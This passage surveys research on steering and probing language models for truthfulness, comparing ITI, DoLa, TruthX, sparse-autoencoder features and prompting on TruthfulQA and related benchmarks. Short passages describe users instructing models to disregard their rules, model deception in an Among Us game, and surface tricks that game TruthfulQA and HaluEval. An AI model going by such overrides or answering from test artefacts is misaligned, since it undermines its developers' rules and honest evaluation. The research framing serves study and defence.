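Li, Patel and colleagues also tried using the probe's own weights as the direction, which helped much less than the difference between averages. *Steering*, a set of course notes by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), describes a theoretical result by Singh and colleagues that offers one reason to prefer the averages. Adding the difference between the averages is the smallest change that makes the average activations for one class of text, such as false statements, match those of another. But the result covers only a shift of exactly that size, applied only to the class that needs correcting. ITI applies a much larger shift to all text, so its strength has to be found by trial and error.

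### What the probes found

The best single head's probe classified answers with 83% accuracy, while the unsteered model answered only about 32% of the questions truthfully. Li, Patel and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model has information about the truth that it doesn't use when writing. But the gap overstates how much unused knowledge the model has, because the probe only classifies existing answers, where guessing would be right about half the time, while the model has to produce a true answer itself.

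Loftus and colleagues also ask whether the selected heads compute truth or only detect patterns that accompany truthful answers. In TruthfulQA, a true answer often denies a popular belief, so a direction that separates true answers from false ones could partly be a direction towards denial or caution. Tests on the same benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities, because caution would also raise the score.

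### Results on TruthfulQA

The researchers compared ITI with two other uses of labelled answers, fine-tuning (further training of the weights) and few-shot prompting. All three methods used the same 5% of TruthfulQA, about 40 questions. The researchers also applied ITI to Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Automatic judges rated the models' written answers. The last column shows the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

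| Model and method | Truthful | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, few-shot prompt and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% |

With the same labelled questions, few-shot prompting made LLaMA's answers as truthful as ITI did and kept them more informative. About 89% of the steered model's answers were informative (the last column divided by the first), compared with all of the prompted model's. A user needs only black-box access to put examples in a prompt, so this experiment does not support the claim that access to internals works better than prompting. Adding ITI to the few-shot prompt raised the combined score by 1.9 points,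 so the two methods partly complement each other.

The gains for Alpaca and Vicuna are much larger, and the paper's summary leads with Alpaca's. But the paper compares each of these models only with its own unsteered version. Both follow instructions, so a prompt asking them to watch for common misconceptions might have helped them more than it would have helped plain LLaMA.

ITI made LLaMA's written answers much more truthful but left its MC1 score at about 26%. MC1, one of the scores for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, is the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct option a higher probability than every false one. The few-shot prompt raised MC1 to 32.5%.

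### Truthful or merely cautious

As Li, Patel and colleagues increased the strength α, the answers became more truthful but less informative, because the model more often replied that it had no comment. The combined score therefore rose and then fell, and they chose a strength near the peak.

Declining to answer more often could explain almost half of LLaMA's gain, since truthfulness rose by 17.5 points while the share of informative answers fell by about 8. It could explain about 9 points of Vicuna's 33-point gain and less than 2 points of Alpaca's 34-point gain. Alpaca's result is therefore the best evidence that steering can change what a model asserts, not just how often it declines to answer.

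*A mini-project for the Neel Nanda MATS track*, a blog post that reuses the original ITI code, points out that replacing a confident false answer with "I don't know" doesn't always raise the combined score. If 30 of 100 answers are truthful and 95 are informative, one such replacement changes the counts to 31 and 94 and raises the score from 28.5% to 29.1%. But if 90 answers are truthful and 80 are informative, the same replacement lowers the score slightly, from 72.0% to 71.9%. The replacement helps only when informative answers outnumber truthful ones. Steered Vicuna's answers are 89% truthful and 84% informative, so withholding another false answer would lower its score.

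### Side effects and other question sets

Steering with ITI also made LLaMA worse at predicting text. Its average loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 8.7 to 11.9. Fine-tuning on the same questions didn't raise the loss. The steered model may still write fluent short answers, but the higher loss matters for anyone who wants to leave steering on during every task.

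To check whether the directions apply beyond TruthfulQA, the researchers reused them on three other sets of questions without refitting. Steering raised the share of right answers from 47% to 51% on Natural Questions, from 90% to 91% on TriviaQA, and from 36% to 40% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. These results suggest that the directions capture more than TruthfulQA's style. However, the gains are small and come from multiple-choice tests. Natural Questions and TriviaQA don't include false options, so the researchers had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question. Choosing between two given answers is easier than recalling the right one, and these tests don't measure whether the steered model would write fewer false statements, such as ones about obscure people.

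### Learned corrections instead of a fixed vector

ITI applies the same shift regardless of what the model is writing about, and several later methods are more flexible. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to split each activation into two parts, one meant to hold the text's meaning and the other its truthfulness. It then finds a direction within the second part that separates true answers from false ones, shifts the activation along it, and converts the result back. The aim is to change how truthful an answer is without changing its subject.

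TruthX raised TruthfulQA scores by an average of 20% across 13 small open models, each with at most 13 billion parameters. The chart behind this figure, on the ICTNLP research group's *TruthX* code page, reports MC1, the multiple-choice score. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the researchers used an editing strength of 4.5 on the multiple-choice test, much stronger than the 1.0 they used when the model wrote its answers.

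The page also shows how the edit changes a written answer. When asked which UFO report turned out to involve aliens, the unedited chat model described five famous cases and said a few had been proven genuine, then added that no conclusive proof exists. The edited model rejected the question's premise from the start, but its opening sentence was garbled and denied that there was accepted evidence of aliens "or any other living organisms". With the edit reversed, the model fluently described the US military rescuing aliens from wreckage at Roswell. A single vector can clearly move this model between sceptical and credulous answers, but it is harder to tell from such examples whether it would also correct a wrong date or name, where scepticism doesn't help.

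Another successor, *TruthFlow* (2025), trains a model to produce a separate correction vector for each question, and reports significant gains in truthfulness that carry over to subjects it had not seen. A more recent refinement of ITI scores how relevant each part of the network is to the target behaviour, then uses the scores to decide where and how strongly to steer. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, its reported truthfulness was on average 20% higher than ITI's, in relative terms. Both methods improve on earlier steering, but beating ITI is weak evidence for the value of access to internals, because a few examples in the prompt had already beaten ITI on LLaMA.

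### DoLa: contrasting late layers with early ones

The methods described so far need answers marked true or false. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", needs almost no marked answers. It uses the model's activations to alter the choice of the next token, but leaves the activations themselves unchanged.

The idea is that a network works out grammar and plausibility in its earlier layers and adds factual knowledge later. If so, a token whose probability rises sharply in the late layers is more likely to be factually right than one that was probable all along. In the researchers' illustration, when a model has to name the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a high probability throughout the layers because it sounds plausible, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises towards the end.

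To get a prediction from an early layer, DoLa applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to that layer's vector. At each token it picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, within a range of layers chosen on a small validation set. It then scores each token by

log(probability in the final layer / probability in the early layer),

and applies softmax to turn the scores back into probabilities. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability drop out, since a ratio between two tiny probabilities could otherwise make a nonsensical token win.

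Suppose the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50, "Olympia" 0.40 and "Tacoma" 0.04, while the early layer gives "Seattle" 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.10. "Tacoma" is excluded because it falls below the cut-off of 0.05. "Seattle" scores log(0.50/0.50) = 0 and "Olympia" scores log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.2 for "Seattle" and 0.8 for "Olympia", so the model now gives the right answer.

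Chuang and colleagues found some support for the idea in LLaMA 7B. When the model wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers. Its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had stopped changing by the middle of the network.

With DoLa, all four LLaMA models gave more written answers on TruthfulQA that were both truthful and informative. Each table cell shows the result without DoLa, then with it.

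| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4% → 42.1% | 96.3% → 98.3% | 26.9% → 40.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 38.8% → 48.8% | 93.6% → 94.9% | 32.4% → 44.6% |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5% → 56.4% | 69.0% → 92.4% | 31.7% → 49.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2% → 54.3% | 84.5% → 94.7% | 34.8% → 49.2% |

The combined scores rose by a similar amount, 12 to 17 points, but for different reasons. The two smaller models made fewer false statements. The 33B model made more, and its combined score rose because it declined to answer less often, with "I have no comment" falling from 38% of answers to 8%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the unmodified 33B model had no comment, while with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide. DoLa thus shifted this model away from caution and toward informativeness, the opposite of ITI's effect. DoLa also corrected some errors. The unmodified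 33B model said the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776, and with DoLa it gave the correct date, August 2.

DoLa added only 1 to 8% to the time per token and did little harm elsewhere. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of questions that require multi-step reasoning, rose by 1 to 4 points. DoLa also made the models repeat earlier sentences more often, so the researchers added a repetition penalty. They acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation a model learned in training.

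### The re-test on ten models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa almost entirely on the first LLaMA family. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, repeated the multiple-choice tests on ten models from seven families, trying several layer ranges and cut-offs for each. These are some of their MC1 scores on TruthfulQA, with the best settings they found for each model:

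| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Only the original model and Pythia, an older research model, improved noticeably, even though the researchers favoured DoLa by picking the settings that scored best on the benchmark itself. With the cut-off of one-tenth that Chuang and colleagues used, Llama 1 7B scored 0.25, slightly below the unmodified model. It reached 0.32 only without a cut-off. The results were similar on FACTOR, where a model has to pick the correct continuation of a news passage. Accuracy rose from 58% to 63% for Llama 1 7B and changed by between −3 and +1 points for the other nine models.

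Da Silva and colleagues also found an error in how the original study scored multiple-choice answers. Normally, an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which are negative, so every extra token lowers the score. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's raw contrast scores without first converting them to probabilities. Those scores were positive, so every extra token raised the total. A false answer of six tokens scoring 0.8 each would get 4.8, while a true answer of twelve tokens scoring 0.5 each would get 6.0 and win because of its length. In some TruthfulQA questions the true answer is the longest, so this error improved the results.

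To show how large the effect could be, Da Silva and colleagues dropped the early layers. They took the ordinary final-layer scores, made them all positive, added 20 to each, and summed them in the same way. This adjustment contains no information about facts, yet it raised Llama 1 7B's MC1 score from 0.26 to 0.32, as much as correctly scored DoLa did. It also raised OLMo's from 0.25 to 0.34, although DoLa hadn't helped OLMo. On MC2, the multiple-choice score based on the share of probability given to true answers, the original study had reported that DoLa raised Llama 1 7B from 0.41 to 0.64, but with correct scoring it reached 0.52.

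The error doesn't affect the written answers, because a model compares single tokens when it writes rather than whole sentences of different lengths. The gains of 12 to 17 points for the first LLaMA models are therefore still valid. They may not extend to newer models, and Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat that test because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 judge it requires.

DoLa failed on most models, seemingly because they lack the pattern it relies on, in which a plausible error becomes probable at an earlier layer than the correct answer. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers from layer to layer. In most models, both stayed near zero through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. If an early layer gives "Seattle" and "Olympia" the same tiny probability, dividing by that number leaves their order unchanged, so the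 contrast adds nothing. The researchers looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training stages but found none. In OLMo, the late jump had already appeared after 100 billion of its 2.7 trillion training tokens.

Despite these results, the early layers may hold factual information in a form that DoLa misses, because DoLa reads them with a step designed for the last layer. Lombardo and colleagues had to train a correction for each layer before they could read next-token predictions from the middle of the network.

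Other kinds of steering also varied from model to model. The same study tested function vectors, a method that averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples, then adds the result to the model's activations on a prompt without any. The tasks included naming a country's capital, translating words and giving antonyms. With the default settings, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 20% of model-task combinations. A full search over heads, layers and strengths raised this to 52%. Function vectors aren't designed to make answers more truthful, but like ITI they assume that a small set of heads is mostly responsible for the behaviour being steered, and for some models and tasks that was false. Da Silva and colleagues also cite Durmus and colleagues (2024), who found that steering towards a chosen feature often had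 unpredictable effects and harmed a model's general abilities.

### Features for known and unknown names

Another way to reduce false answers is to check whether the model recognises what a question is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of this recognition in Google's open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a list of many thousands of feature values, almost all zero. Each feature has its own direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by the feature values, approximates the original activation. Researchers train the autoencoder without labels and work out afterwards what the features respond to.

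The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The separation score is the difference between these two rates, so a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a general signal, they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name.

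The best features were in the middle layers and worked across all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were active more often, as expected.

Steering with a feature means adding its direction to the activation at the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, while strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the normal model declined, but the steered one invented an answer. Altering the weights so that no part of the network could write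 in the "unknown" direction made the model decline far less often. These results show that the "unknown" feature helps cause the refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Some attention heads in the later layers copy facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer. Ferrando and colleagues also found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces their attention even to known names, so they copy less of the information needed for the answer.

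This form of steering controls whether the model refuses to answer, not whether its answers are correct. The "unknown" feature also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous player, and no experiment in the study replaced a false answer with a correct one. The steering strengths were large, at around twice the length of the activation. To reduce false answers, a user would need a detector so that the steering applied only to questions the model was likely to get wrong. *AxBench*, a comparison of steering methods that Da Silva and colleagues cite, found prompting more effective than steering with such features.

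The features contain information that direct questions don't bring out. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the features moved its reply only slightly in the expected direction. The team also searched an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, for features that predict a wrong answer before the model starts to write it. The best one responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model didn't decline. The study didn't run a sampling method on the same questions, so this score doesn't show whether the feature beats black-box detection.

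### A small test in medicine

Names of films and basketball players are fairly easy to sort into known and unknown. Hackathon participants tried the approach on medical questions with Llama 3.1 8B, using an autoencoder that covered one middle layer. In their first experiment, the model had to judge a student's proposed answer to an exam question, and that answer was often wrong. The team trained several kinds of classifier on the feature values from 1,623 such questions to predict the model's errors. Each classifier was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

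In a second experiment, they followed Ferrando and colleagues more closely. They asked two questions about each of several thousand diseases and kept those where the model got both right or both wrong. Some features were more common for unknown diseases, including one labelled as the assistant needing clarification, but none appeared only for unknown diseases. The team suspected that larger models partly know many diseases, so two questions aren't enough to separate known from unknown. They also examined only one layer, so they may have missed features elsewhere in the network.

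Steering gave one positive result, which came from strengthening a feature for medical imaging techniques. At one strength, the model's rate of false judgments fell by 6% from a baseline of 26%. The team's account doesn't make clear whether this means 6 percentage points, to about 20%, or 6% of the baseline, to about 24%. On a set the size of their 406 test questions, that would be about 24 fewer false answers in the first case and about six in the second. At some lower strengths the rate rose, to as much as 75%, so the improvement depended on finding one narrow setting.

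The feature that reduced errors also has no obvious connection with whether the model knows a disease. A more natural candidate for steering was a feature about not recommending medical interventions, which was one of the most useful to the classifiers and was usually active when the model knew the disease. Steering with that feature only increased the number of false answers.

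## Does steering beat good prompting on the same model?

A few examples in the prompt matched inference-time intervention (ITI) on LLaMA 7B. Many later papers still compare a steered model only with the unsteered one or with other kinds of steering. A better test uses the same model and the same labelled questions for steering and prompting. In most tests close to this, prompting does at least as well as steering. Steering looks better on very small models, when added to a prompt with only a few examples, and when a user tries to override the prompt.

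### The Gemini experiment

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja ran such a test at Google DeepMind, where they could change the activations of Gemini 1.5, a closed commercial model. They used 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA in three ways. They put all 256 into the prompt as worked examples, trained a steering vector on them, and fine-tuned the model on them with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights.

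ITI computes its directions by subtracting one average from another. Turner and Kurzeja instead trained their vector by preference optimization, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The training adjusts the vector to increase

log(*p*ᵥ(right) / *p*(right)) − log(*p*ᵥ(wrong) / *p*(wrong)),

where *p* is the probability the model normally gives an answer and *p*ᵥ is its probability with the vector added. If the vector raises the right answer from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the wrong one from 0.6 to 0.4, this quantity rises from 0 to 0.81. The training also subtracts the vector and then favours the wrong answer, so that the vector works in both directions.

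Google updated Gemini 1.5 during the project, and the results changed with it. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA questions outside the training set.

| Method | First version of Flash | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and steering vector | 93.3% | no gain over LoRA |

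Steering added about 16 points to the first version and 18 to the second, while the gain from examples grew from 4 points to 20. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version learned poorly from examples in its prompt, which made their baseline too weak. On 256 questions, the final gap of 2.4 points is about six answers, too few to show that prompting is better than steering. But steering was no longer ahead, and the project ended.

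The other encouraging results also disappeared on the second version. On the first, another Gemini model rated the steered model's free-form answers better in 56.6% of comparisons. On the second, steering made free-form answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was steered. A team at Google that had strongly preferred steering for its own application now strongly preferred a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

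The vector had also seemed to help on HaluEval, where a model judges whether a proposed answer is made up. In one case accuracy rose from 25% to 56%. The researchers later found that they had reversed the answer key. Because each question has two possible answers, accuracy would actually have fallen from 75% to 44%. Turner announced the results as largely negative and credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic of steering, with predicting them better.

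### What the multiple-choice tests reward

The researchers also came to doubt that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version measures truthfulness. One question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about, and two of the four options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing. Since only one answer can be correct, a test-taker can rule out both without knowing the song. Turner also estimated that choosing the option least like the others would answer 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for random guessing.

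Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simply combining the two tricks could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. In practice, Gemini got about two-thirds right when it applied the tricks to the options alone. HaluEval has an even simpler flaw. On its question-answering part, calling every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination is right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 63% of the time when it judged the content.

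TruthfulQA's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They argue that earlier models probably hadn't exploited the flaw much. If the extra options had given useful clues, capable models should have scored higher with them, but nearly all scored higher on the new version. This is weak evidence, because guessing is also easier with two options than with five. Their stronger argument is that the original scoring compares probabilities computed separately for each answer, so the model never sees the rival options and can't look for the odd one out.

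The new version still has patterns that a model could learn. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of each answer, including length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation mattered most. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues accept that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. On HaluEval's question-answering part, the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

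These patterns matter for steering because a vector computed from true and false answers includes every systematic difference between them. If true answers more often begin with "No", the vector will partly push the model towards saying "No". Prompting has the same problem, since 256 worked examples can also teach a model the pattern. The scores of 92.6% and 95% on Gemini may therefore both come partly from learning the patterns of this particular test. To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 question pairs on which the six features do barely better than guessing.

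### AxBench and better-trained vectors

In the largest comparison of steering with prompting, *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked Google's open Gemma 2 models to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the reply. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two models, and did not use TruthfulQA. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which they put before the user's request. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example of such a prompt, which tells the model to mention programming constructs even when the user asks how to make a cake.

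A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't win by repeating the concept endlessly.

Prompting averaged 0.894. Adding the difference between average activations, much as ITI does, averaged 0.239, and steering with sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165. The best steering method, Wu and colleagues' own, reached 0.543. They tuned the steering strength separately for every concept, so a poor choice of strength doesn't explain the gap.

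The same study also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, and the methods ranked very differently than they did for steering. Linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.940, slightly above the 0.929 for asking a language model. But steering along the probes' directions scored only 0.098, among the worst results. So a direction that separates two kinds of text well may work poorly for producing either kind.

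Some of the gap came from how researchers had trained the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which also learns from pairs of answers. The preference method behind the Gemini experiment measures improvement against the original model's probabilities, which tends to keep the steered model close to the original. RePS drops that comparison because steering can call for replies that the original model would hardly ever write, such as one about cake that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. It also varies the steering strength during training. This table compares single vectors with prompting on the AxBench task.

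| Model and layer | Prompting | Difference of averages | Earlier preference method | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.217 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | – | – | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | – | – | 1.269 |

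On the Gemma 2 models, RePS closed almost three-quarters of the average gap between prompting and steering with the difference of averages. It beat prompting in one of the two tests on the smallest model, but prompting did better on every larger model.

Two papers improved steering's results further. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that sparse autoencoders can come close to LoRA on AxBench if researchers use labelled data to choose and name the features. This still falls short of prompting, since LoRA averaged only 0.615 in the original study. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering method to copy a successful prompt's effect on the activations, varying the strength at each token. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench, but prompting stays ahead on IFEval, which tests more complex instructions.

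AxBench tests steering toward concepts in general, not factuality. Making a model mention a bridge takes roughly the same change in every reply, which suits a fixed vector. A correct birth date and a correct capital have only their correctness in common, so a method could do well on AxBench without reducing false answers.

### Effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Steering can backfire on many questions without the average score showing it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets were about a model's opinions or personality, and one was TruthfulQA. For each question, they measured how far steering moved the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer. If the desired answer leads by 1 without steering, a lead of 2 with steering counts as a success and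 a lead of 0.5 counts as a failure, even though the model would still choose the desired answer.

On several question sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour the researchers wanted to change. For example, a vector might work better when the desired answer was labelled A than when it was labelled B, even though the training data had balanced the two labels. The effects also depended more on the question set than on which of two models the researchers steered.

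Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 of these sets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on between 3% and 50% in individual sets. They attributed this partly to how the steering vector is made, which is by taking the difference between the activations for the two answers to each training question and averaging these differences. If one difference is (1, 0.2) and another is (−1, 0.2), the average is (0, 0.2), which is nearly at right angles to both. Steering worked best where the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

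Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggests that many behaviours have no single direction for a vector to follow. A developer can check for this before deployment by measuring how well the training differences agree. These experiments show that an average gain of a few points may combine many improvements with nearly as many losses. They don't show that steering is less reliable than prompting, because an instruction in the prompt can also backfire on some questions.

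### Newer tests on factual questions

Two studies from late 2025 found large gains from adding steering to a prompt that already contained examples. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) built steering vectors from questions that three small open models had answered correctly or incorrectly. They compared steering with a prompt containing ten worked examples drawn from each model's mistakes. Across tasks, steering alone was not consistently better than the examples alone. Using both raised accuracy by 16 to 18 points over the examples alone, averaged over TruthfulQA and a test of whether models flatter the user.

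The vectors used far more data than the prompts did. Cui and Chen used up to 60% of each set of questions to build the vectors and another 20% to choose the layer and strength. For TruthfulQA, that is about 650 questions in all, while the prompt contained ten. After the Gemini result, the obvious baseline is a prompt with hundreds of examples. The gains also didn't extend to general knowledge. Steering had inconsistent effects on science and law-exam questions, and the vectors for TruthfulQA substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU's exam questions.

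The best evidence for steering is the free-form results in *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025). An attention head's query vector determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and value vectors carry information from those tokens. DISCO steers the queries and values, whereas ITI steers the head's output. The researchers compared ten kinds of steering on the revised TruthfulQA, with a few worked examples in the prompt for every question. GPT-4o judged whether the free-form answers were both truthful and informative.

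| Model and test | Few examples only | With ITI | With the best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 72.0% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | 46.1% | 67.1% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | 83.5% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, free-form | 67.5% | 67.5% | 90.5% |

These gains are much larger than the one from adding ITI to a few-shot prompt on the original LLaMA 7B, and the models are newer. They also can't come from declining to answer more often, because an uninformative answer scores zero. But the vectors again used many more labelled answers than the prompt did, and both the training and the test questions came from TruthfulQA. The main results don't include a prompt with hundreds of examples, so they don show whether steering would beat one. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*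 (2026) describes a later method that raised the free-form score of Llama 3 8B by about 17% and kept over 96% of its answers informative, but its baselines were other kinds of steering.

Steering does much worse on plain recall questions. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, then steered the models along the direction that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths they tried. The test was narrow, since it changed one layer at the position just before the answer, while ITI changes many heads at every token. A correction rate of exactly zero may also mean that the change was too weak to alter many answers.

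*HACK* (2025) separates false answers that a model gives even though it has stored the right one from those it gives because it lacks the knowledge. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, steering attention heads reduced errors of the first kind but not the second, and it made up to 7% of correct answers wrong. This suggests that steering can't supply missing knowledge, a limit it shares with prompting without documents.

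Steering also has side effects other than lost accuracy. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three open models and got much less conclusive results on hallucination than on refusals or social bias. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' stated political views, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), three steering methods made two small models more truthful but quickly lowered their accuracy on common-sense, programming and mathematics questions.

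### Shorter prompts, conditional steering and ignored instructions

Even if steering only matches prompting, it may be more efficient. Tan and colleagues point out that it adds nothing to the prompt, which saves computation and leaves the whole context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, for other uses. At 100 tokens per example, 256 examples would add 25,600 tokens to every request. The saving matters when the alternative is a prompt this long, but it is small when a one-sentence instruction would do. LoRA also adds nothing to the prompt, and on the second version of Gemini it scored at least as well as steering. Steering's advantage over LoRA is that it takes less storage. Cui and Chen estimate that a vector for a 7-billion-parameter model takes under 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a LoRA add-on, so a developer could store thousands of vectors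 and switch between them.

A developer can also apply a vector only when it is likely to help. In the conditional setting Siu and colleagues describe, the software compares the model's activations with a stored pattern and steers only if they are similar enough. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that a product would need something like this, because when Gemini reasoned step by step, their vector helped slightly on TruthfulQA but lowered accuracy on MMLU. A program can also add an instruction only to selected prompts, so a fair test would compare that with conditional steering on the same questions.

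The evidence for steering is better in cases where a model ignores its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave Gemma models 20 rules to follow, then had users tell the models to disregard them. With the rules in a system prompt, the 12B model scored 0.427 out of 2 and the 27B model 0.275. With steering vectors enforcing the rules, they scored 0.870 and 0.734. Prompting worked less well on the larger model, apparently because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better. Without an attack, prompting was better than steering at keeping a concept out of replies. The change of preference inside Google fits this pattern, since steering was more useful on the version of Gemini that followed instructions less well.

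*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that steering toward honesty can also counter a harmful system prompt. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors win by lying to the other players, one form of honesty steering cut the impostors' win rate from 51% to 5%, and another cut it to 20%. A model playing an impostor already has information about its role, so steering only has to stop it from contradicting that information. Correcting a wrong date or name is harder, and these results don't show that steering can do it.

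## Do hidden states reveal false answers better than repeated sampling does?

A direction in a model's activations can help identify false answers even if it can't be used to correct them, because detection requires only a reliably measurable difference between true and false answers. The main alternative to using activations for detection is repeated sampling, which requires neither access to the weights nor labelled answers.

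### How a probe is built

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Put a set of questions to the model and keep its answers.
2. Mark each answer true or false, either by hand or with another language model that sees the correct answer.
3. Record the hidden states at one layer for every token of each answer, and average them. This gives one vector per answer.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the mark from the vector.

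The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which estimates

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

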